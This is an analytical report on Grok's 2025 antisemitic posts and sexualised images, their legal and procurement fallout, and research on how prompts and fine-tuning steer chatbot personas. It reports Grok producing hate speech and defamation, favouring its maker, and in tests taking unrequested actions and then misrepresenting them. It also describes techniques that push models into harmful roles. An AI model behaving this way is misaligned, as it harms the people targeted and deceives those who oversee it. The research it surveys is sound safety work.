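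The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, more than six months after Poland's letter. By then users had been getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives such images as its example of illegal content. The full press release, which IT-Online reprints, mentions the antisemitic posts only as background. According to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*, Gawkowski said that the Commission had acted at Poland's request, but the timing suggests that the images were decisive. The investigation covers illegal content in general, so it could include the July posts, but the Commission hasn't said whether it will.

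One suspected breach, X's failure to assess Grok's risks before launch, may be fairly easy to prove. The DSA requires platforms to assess a new feature before launch if it could critically affect their risks, and to give the Commission the report. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have included the bot because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission would need to show what X failed to assess, not what caused a particular post.

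On 3 December 2026 the case was still undecided. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but for deceptive blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and inadequate access to data for researchers. Even that fine has become a diplomatic dispute, with the US Justice Department applying in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have a European court annul it (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

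In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill that would have let the authorities order platforms to remove illegal content. He said it would introduce "administrative censorship". The government drafted two replacement bills later that month.

### Why the sexualised images drew a stronger response

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok over the images in January 2026, and authorities in Britain, Ireland and California opened investigations. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and each image of a real child has an identifiable victim. Praise of Hitler is lawful in the United States and a crime in only some other countries. This suggests that regulators could act more readily where the content was plainly illegal. The scale may also have prompted them to act, since Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child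 sexual abuse. But Brussels has not reached a quick decision even on clearly illegal content, and she doubts that the DSA can deal with more contested harms if it fails in this case.

### Whose words are they?

Most internet law treats platforms as hosts of posts that users write. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a platform from liability for information that someone else provided, but it does not protect a company that helped to create the information. X hosts what its users post, but xAI's model composes Grok's answers, so there is a good argument that Section 230 doesn't apply to them.

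How much a user contributes to a Grok post varies. Someone who dictates a sentence for Grok to repeat has more or less written it. The people who requested violent fantasies about Will Stancil chose the victim and the subject, and Grok supplied the details. In the "Cindy Steinberg" exchange, the user asked only who a woman was, and Grok added the accusation and the remark about her surname. xAI's instructions had encouraged such additions, which strengthens the case for holding the company responsible.

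If a Grok reply counts as xAI's own speech, the First Amendment protects most hateful opinions in it, and Americans generally can't sue over praise of Hitler. False factual claims about a particular person get less protection, so the woman whom Grok accused of celebrating children's deaths would have a stronger claim than someone it had merely insulted. She would still have to show fault, and since a model has no intentions for a court to examine, the case would probably depend on whether xAI had been careless in designing or testing it.

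The radio host Mark Walters lost such a case against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court noted OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. Many people saw Grok's public reply about the woman, so a warning to the person who asked would have protected her less.

Someone suing xAI could argue that Grok was a defective product. xAI's explanation for the July posts fits this theory well, because the company said an update had accidentally restored old instructions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed some product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions. She declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. However, product liability law mainly compensates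 people for physical injury and damaged property, so it offers little to someone a chatbot has insulted or lied about.

Gawkowski said that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not artificial intelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Poland To Flag Musk’s xAI Grok Chatbot To EU Over Offensive Remark* (2025). That doesn't settle whether free speech protects a chatbot's posts, because a company may express itself through a chatbot and readers have rights to receive information. The EU Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk largely avoid the problem, since X must deal with the risks of its service whoever wrote the posts.

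### Pressure from Congress and the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called Grok's July output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Malay Mail (2025) reports that the League was among those who complained before the account's posts started to disappear. It had no legal power over xAI but could explain to the public why phrases such as "every damn time" were antisemitic.

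Members of a congressional task force on antisemitism also wrote to xAI in July, in a letter that Senator John Hickenlooper's office published. They asked about the testing of the May update, which was a good question because the answer could help show whether different testing would have prevented the weakness in July. A letter from legislators does not compel an answer, and xAI doesn't appear to have published one. A committee can subpoena documents or testimony, but none seems to have done so over these posts.

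### The 42-cent agreement

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, had planned to offer Grok to federal workers but dropped the plan after the July posts. In August it announced agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots at $1 per agency. On 25 September it added Grok at 42 cents per agency, under an agreement that covers unclassified work and runs until March 2027.

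xAI therefore joined the programme about seven weeks after OpenAI. The delay cost it almost nothing in direct revenue, because a hundred agencies would have paid $42 between them. The companies were practically giving their chatbots away, probably in the hope that agencies would get used to them and later pay more. A short delay could matter if it let competitors establish themselves first, but there is no public evidence that it did.

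### From a Pentagon contract to military networks

The Defense Department announced its contract with xAI on 14 July 2025, two days after the company's apology. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. The posts did not stop the award, but the department had probably been preparing it for some time, so the date doesn't show that officials saw the posts and thought them unimportant. In *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, Swindle (2025) reported the contract alongside the Commission's summons to xAI.

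In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Defense Department would add Grok to its classified and unclassified networks. Court filings in June revealed that the military had used a government version of Grok in its Maven Smart System during operations against Iran. According to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Maven supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Those figures cover the whole system and don't show what Grok contributed. In August the department added Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, where staff can use it with sensitive but unclassified information.

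### Arguments for and against the purchases

Buying from several companies makes the government less dependent on any one of them and helps keep prices down. Hegseth also wanted AI "without ideological constraints", which was close to how Musk had advertised Grok. The July posts are poor evidence of how a military version would behave. xAI said the fault was in software for the reply bot on X, and a government version can have different instructions and doesn't need to read arguments on social media.

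Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Pentagon contract in a September 2025 letter to Hegseth. She cited Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation, and asked whether Musk's companies might benefit improperly from government data he had access to while leading the administration's cost-cutting team. In August, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and more than 30 other organisations had urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that Grok failed the standard in the administration's own July executive order, which required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

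The separate government version addresses only some of these objections. Between February and July 2025, xAI's controls failed three times to keep unsuitable instructions out of Grok's context. Those were failures in the company's procedures, so they could affect any of its products. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, though xAI may have had other staff monitoring Grok.

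Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a more relevant warning for government buyers than "MechaHitler". They happened without a hostile thread to imitate, and xAI's developers apparently traced the cause to the model itself. An official would immediately notice a chatbot that praised Hitler, but might not notice one that slightly favoured its owner's businesses when comparing suppliers. The risk is plausible because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, is a major military contractor. The 2026 test of 21 models described earlier found that xAI's favoured their own maker the most, although it didn't include the government version.

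Agencies could reduce these risks by writing their own system prompt, testing a fixed version of Grok on their own tasks and refusing any update they hadn't tested. They could also ask Grok to compare xAI or SpaceX with competitors, then swap the companies' names and see whether the answer changed. Neither the GSA nor the Defense Department seems to have published results of such tests.

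## What the episodes show about fragile character

By xAI's account, a few retired lines of instructions turned a fact-checking bot into one that recommended Hitler, while the underlying language model stayed the same. This suggests that the bot's character was fragile. A chatbot's character is the pattern of values, manner and self-description that it shows across conversations. It is fragile if a small change in instructions, context or training replaces it with a very different one. Since early 2025, researchers have deliberately produced such changes in character in many models and traced some of them to patterns inside the network. Hardly any of this work used Grok, and the best-known experiments retrained the model, so the findings apply only partly to the events of 2025.

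### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. Nothing in the examples concerned people or politics. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes said they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the main test questions about 20% of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

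*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. A model first learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, and each example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a user's program is probably not a conscientious helper, so training on such answers makes the model more likely to imitate someone malicious. The same answers no longer cause broad misalignment when the user asks for insecure code, presumably because fulfilling that request isn't a sign of malice.

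The training data can even be harmless. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Betley's group calls such effects weird generalization. In one experiment, the group trained a model on about 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and could not identify him on its own, but the model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

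In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same broad effect as training on bad code. They then used software to break the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, or features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened them one at a time in the original model to see which made it misbehave.

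The most powerful feature was one that Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona". It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and in chats when a user tells the model to play a role to get around its rules. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained versions behave better. Several of the other powerful features related to sarcasm. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to an "edgy persona" or a "bad boy persona". The damage was easy to undo, as further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

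Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models that anyone can download (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each test question resembled the harmful training data. The retrained model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Presenting the same bad advice as computer code roughly halved the effect. They conclude that the training's effects spread to similar questions and that it does not give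 the model one general evil character.

### Locating a character inside the network

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a trait that the researchers have chosen. They instruct a model to show the trait, then instruct it to avoid the trait, and compare its internal activity in the two cases. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same method and gives the formula, which without its subscripts is:

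v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

Here h(x) is the average activity in one layer of the network over the answer x. The first sum runs over D⁺, the answers that show the trait, and the second over D⁻, the answers that don't. The persona vector v is therefore the mean activity with the trait minus the mean activity without it. Adding v to the network's activity makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting v makes it show less.

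Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to predict a prompt's effect before the model had written anything. They gave models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activity at the end of the prompt pointed along v. This measure correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait (r = 0.75 to 0.83). The correlation came mostly from the difference between encouraging and discouraging prompts, and the method was less reliable for subtle differences. It may therefore be less reliable for instructions like those xAI appended to Grok's prompt, which didn't openly ask for hatred.

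*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested system prompts that called for a trait at five strengths. The internal score rose roughly linearly with the strength. If Grok 3 worked the same way, a mild instruction should have caused only a mild shift, and something else, such as the hostility that built up within a thread, must have caused the rest of the shift.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these patterns in one model already after 0.22% of its first round of training. Later training changed how strongly the model expressed them but did not erase them, so training a chatbot to behave well leaves the patterns for bad characters in the network.

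In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues examined how firmly training holds a model to a good character. They had three models from Google, Alibaba and Meta play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers for each role. They then subtracted the average activity during role play from the average activity when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, which they call the Assistant axis, shows how far a model has moved from its default character.

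Lu and colleagues then gave the models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt describing a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Keeping activity along the axis from falling below its usual level reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on the tests of ability.

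In Meta's model, the traits least like the default Assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. Irreverent and flippant were also among the least Assistant-like traits in Alibaba's model. xAI had promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak", and the instructions restored on 7 July described it as "maximally based". If Grok resembles these models, xAI was directing it away from the region where models behave most reliably.

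Alibaba's model answered harmful questions more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant persona, so distance from that persona is not harmful in itself.

### Retraining, instructions and loose text

According to xAI, the faults of May and July came from text in the reply bot's context, not from fine-tuning. The 20% figure for models fine-tuned on insecure code is therefore not evidence of how often Grok would be expected to misbehave.

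Li and colleagues compared the two routes directly. They made each of four models worse in three ways, then had another model score the answers for harm from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average harm score | Correlation between distance from the training data and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| A system prompt instructing the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the context | 17.5 | 0.43 |

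In this experiment, the system prompt did more damage than the retraining. This weakens the journalist Max Read's argument, made shortly after the July posts in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality. But the experiment's prompt, unlike xAI's, contained an explicit instruction to be evil.

The correlations in the last column suggest that fine-tuning and the evil prompt also work differently. After fine-tuning, the harm was greatest on questions that resembled the training data. With the evil prompt there was no consistent pattern, and the models differed from each other much more than the averages show. So emergent misalignment doesn't help much in predicting which of Grok's replies a bad instruction would affect.

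A model's answers can shift even when its context contains no instruction to behave badly. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional figures to invite to dinner. The prompt first gave five short examples of an assistant naming a number when asked to think of one. When the numbers were mostly codes used by white supremacists, the mid-sized model in a few cases invited only Nazi leaders. The largest model's guest lists became somewhat darker but never consisted only of Nazi leaders, and the smallest model's lists hardly changed. Each condition had 100 trials, but the study used only one question.

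A prompt can bring out bad characters already present in a model, just as training can. Marks and colleagues point out that the same persona vectors, which are patterns of activity in the network, are involved in both kinds of change. Nobody has shown that these patterns were active in Grok 3 on 8 July. Only xAI could check, by recording the network's activity as it processes the original threads.

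Some people suspected that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on the replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". If it had, the retraining experiments would apply directly. Some of the replies made false claims about second-hand smoke and Covid vaccines, which closely resemble the incorrect health advice that Wang and colleagues used. That advice caused broad misalignment when it made up only a quarter of the training data. But there is no evidence that xAI trained on the replies, and the fault was confined to the reply bot, which counts against the suspicion.

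### "Politically incorrect" as a type of person

None of the instructions xAI is known to have used in July mentioned Jews. One hypothesis is that phrases such as "politically incorrect" and "based" led the model to imitate the kind of person who uses them online. Models are trained on many posts by people who say they aren't afraid to offend, including comedians, contrarian economists and antisemites. An instruction that describes only the attitude these people share doesn't specify which of their views the model should express.

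A calculation with made-up figures shows how the clues could combine. Suppose that 1% of the writers a model might imitate are antisemitic trolls, which is odds of 1 to 99. If an instruction not to fear offending people is four times as likely to fit a troll as anyone else, the share rises to about 4%. An angry thread and a Jewish-sounding surname, each with the same weight, would raise the odds to 64 to 99, or about 39%. A network doesn't calculate like this step by step. But if clues multiply the odds in a similar way, the published line about politically incorrect claims could do little visible harm for 31 hours and still contribute to the extremist posts once the other clues were present.

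The hypothesis also explains the odd mixture of targets on 8 July, which neither a shift to the right nor a habit of insulting everybody fully explains. A certain kind of troll abuses politicians of every party but keeps returning to Jewish surnames. Mahadevan, of the Poynter Institute, offered a simpler explanation when he told Czopek that turning "the dial for politically incorrect" produces a flood of politically incorrect posts. That would explain more offensive opinions about crime or immigration, but not the choice of this particular meme.

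The economist Paul Krugman suggested a related reason in *The Road to MechaHitler*. He argued that language models usually summarise informed opinion on climate and economic policy well, and that the American right regards that opinion as left-wing. He blamed the July posts on Musk's attempt to push Grok away from it. A model that is no longer allowed to rely on ordinary experts and journalists has to imitate other people, and many of the people who distrust both groups believe several conspiracy theories at once. Krugman's argument fits the weekend's answers about Hollywood better than the praise of Hitler, which goes far beyond rejecting expert opinion.

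Later evidence suggests that Grok does treat one opinion as a clue to others. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, users revealed their politics while discussing abortion and then asked about gun control. Among models from six companies, only Grok gave answers on gun control that followed the political identity the user had shown on abortion. The test used Grok 4.3, a year after the July posts, and it concerns how Grok sees the user, not Grok's own character. But guessing someone's views on guns from their views on abortion is the same kind of inference.

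Grok can also adopt a manner of speaking without the opinions that might come with it. Migliarini and colleagues describe a user who asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal, with swearing and in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok added the slang and swearing and kept the offer of help. The July posts may have turned out differently because xAI's instructions described who Grok was, while this user assigned a voice for one task. That explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone varies phrases such as "maximally based" in the same threads and counts the results.

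### A thin character

The simplest reading is that Grok had a name and a sense of humour but very little to keep its behaviour within bounds. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after the July posts, supports this reading. It describes system prompt instructions as the company's "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias. Even with those instructions, Grok 4 contradicted its own stated beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test that pressures models to lie.

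If the character depends on a description in the prompt, any other text there can interfere with it. This seems to have happened in July, when the prompt included an old description of Grok alongside the current one. The searches for Musk's opinions also fit this explanation. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it had no settled answer and searched for one, as it later did when asked for its surname.

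The May posts are a poor example of fragile character. According to the text Tufekci obtained, someone had ordered Grok to treat the white genocide claim as real, but most of its replies did not endorse it. Czopek quotes a reply to a post about a baseball player's pay that did not mention baseball but still reported that South African courts had called the idea "imagined". Grok's tone and general outlook had barely changed. Only the July posts clearly fit the definition of a fragile character, and mainly those in hostile threads.

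Grok's factual opinions kept coming back despite years of complaints from Musk. They rest on an enormous amount of training text. How Grok expressed them and what it refused to do seem to have depended much more on instructions, so "thin" describes those parts of its character better than it describes its opinions.

A loose hold on character seems to be common in current models. The models that Lu and colleagues tested came from three other companies, and all of them gave harmful answers most of the time when a prompt assigned them a bad enough role. This gives xAI some defense, as does the fact that most people who tagged Grok on 8 July probably got an ordinary reply. But if models are this easily swayed by prompts, they need protection outside the prompt. Messing told Engadget that he would have trained a model not to produce racist answers, or at least run a separate program to detect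 hate speech. xAI announced such a filter only after the posts.

### Obedience to bad instructions

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Compliance with the company's own prompts almost completely explains the May episode. Somebody wrote an instruction about South Africa, and Grok followed it even when replying to photographs of puppies. On this reading, Grok's character did not change, because it was following bad instructions as readily as it had followed earlier ones.

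In July, too, Grok closely followed several of its appended instructions, including the one to match a post's tone. But it ignored the instruction to admit when it was guessing, and nobody had told it to comment on the surname Steinberg. The instructions can explain why its posts were angry and provocative, but not why they were antisemitic.

Grok's searches for Musk's posts are the hardest case to explain as obedience, since no known instruction told Grok to make them. One could argue that Grok inferred what its maker wanted, and that a good assistant also acts on unstated wishes. But obedience would then cover any behaviour an employer might conceivably like, and the explanation would no longer rule anything out.

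Making Grok less obedient would weaken a safeguard that depends on its ability to follow instructions. xAI reports that Grok 4 refuses far more harmful requests when its system prompt includes the refusal policy, because the model reasons about the policy before answering. A safer design would let a prompt freely change a chatbot's subject and style but give it much less power over a few fixed limits. xAI's results in the same report suggest that this is possible. With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered about 1% of requests for help with serious crimes when the system prompt contained an attempt to disable those safeguards, though the test did not cover hate speech.

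### The owner's aims

Perhaps Grok never had a good character for the instructions to displace, because xAI had always wanted it to be provocative and to share Musk's enemies. The computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek that developers align every model with some set of ideals, and that chatbots reflect their creators. Musk publicly asked for a less progressive Grok, and according to CBS News he has said that xAI selects its training data. thezvi did not think the run of incidents, each worse than the last, was just bad luck.

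Grok's searches for Musk's opinions support this reading most directly, since xAI itself said that Grok was trying to align itself with the company. The July prompt also supports it. Musk wanted politically incorrect answers, his staff wrote an instruction permitting them, and the New York Times found that Grok's answers on government and the economy then moved to the right.

The evidence from May is mixed. The subject was one of Musk's favourites, but xAI disowned the instruction, and Grok had just corrected his post about the white crosses. In July it blamed his budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods. A chatbot built mainly to repeat its owner's views would not have corrected or blamed him. Grok's praise of Hitler also embarrassed xAI when it was about to launch a new model and receive a Pentagon contract.

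The best answer to these objections distinguishes Musk's aims from their results. An owner can aim for irreverence without foreseeing that a model will associate it with antisemitic memes, and Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes. On this account, his aims can explain why xAI pushed Grok toward irreverence and accepted the risk, while the content of the worst posts came from the model's training and the threads it was replying to. This explanation doesn't require a secret order from Musk, but it makes xAI responsible for more than a software error, because the company chose the direction in which it pushed Grok.

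### What users contributed

Users certainly pushed Grok toward extreme answers. Some chose the victims of its violent fantasies, and others fed it Nazi memes to see what would happen. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message accounts for 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next answer falls on the Assistant axis. The model's previous position mattered less. If Grok is similar, the question immediately before each answer on 8 July had a great deal of influence on it, particularly the request for a historical figure to deal with "this problem".

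*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper about how AI systems keep a stable identity, cites the violent posts about Will Stancil as an example of an immediate and complete failure to hold on to safety goals under hostile questioning, unlike the gradual drift that can occur in long conversations. That description fits the Stancil posts well enough, but not the Steinberg thread, where Grok made the first antisemitic remark in answer to a simple question and became more extreme over several replies.

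The May replies contradict this reading, since people had asked about baseball and a puppy. Willison's request for a one-word answer on Israel and Palestine was something of a trap, but it didn't mention Musk, and its wording invited a search, which is far from an attack.

The timing also makes it hard to blame users. X had plenty of hostile users both in June, when Grok was still calling claims of Jewish control antisemitic, and after xAI repaired the bot. The change on 7 July was in the text that xAI's software gave the model. Users then found the weakness within hours and made its effects much worse, as one should expect when thousands of strangers can question a bot in public.

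### Would another model have done the same?

If any steerable model would have turned into "MechaHitler" under xAI's instructions, the posts show little about Grok in particular. The experiments partly support this view. An evil system prompt worked on all four models that Li and colleagues tried, and harmful roles worked on all three in the Assistant axis study. In earlier work, researchers got racist and antisemitic text from nine models by repeatedly asking for something worse.

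The prompts in the Assistant axis study were much stronger provocations than xAI's. They described characters such as an extremist who promotes violence, while xAI's described someone blunt, engaging and sceptical. The study's result of 65% or more therefore doesn't show whether prompts like xAI's would have any effect.

Models also respond differently to the same treatment. The harmful roles succeeded 65% of the time with one model and 89% with another. In Abram's dinner test, three Claude models gave three different results. Abram doubts that the smallest was better behaved and thinks it made fewer associations with the numbers. If so, resistance to a bad prompt isn't always a sign of good character, and a more capable model could be easier to push into bad behavior.

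Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is one of the few comparisons that include Grok. Two language models played the user in 181 difficult scenarios, many designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. One of the two also graded the conversations, along with two other models. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. More often than any other model tested, it took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. Anthropic competes with xAI, though two of the three graders came from Google and OpenAI. The result shows that companies' models differ under pressure, but it concerns deception by Grok 4, not extremist posts by Grok 3.

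The absence of a similar scandal at other large companies in 2025 is weak evidence that their models were sturdier, because none of those companies had put a bot with instructions like these into public arguments at a rate of thousands of replies an hour. Kröger and Barkett could shift the answers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with a sentence or two of ideology, so those models could be steered too. Their makers could test in an afternoon whether they would have gone from "not afraid to offend" to praising Hitler, since xAI published the appended instructions and screenshots of the threads are easy to find.
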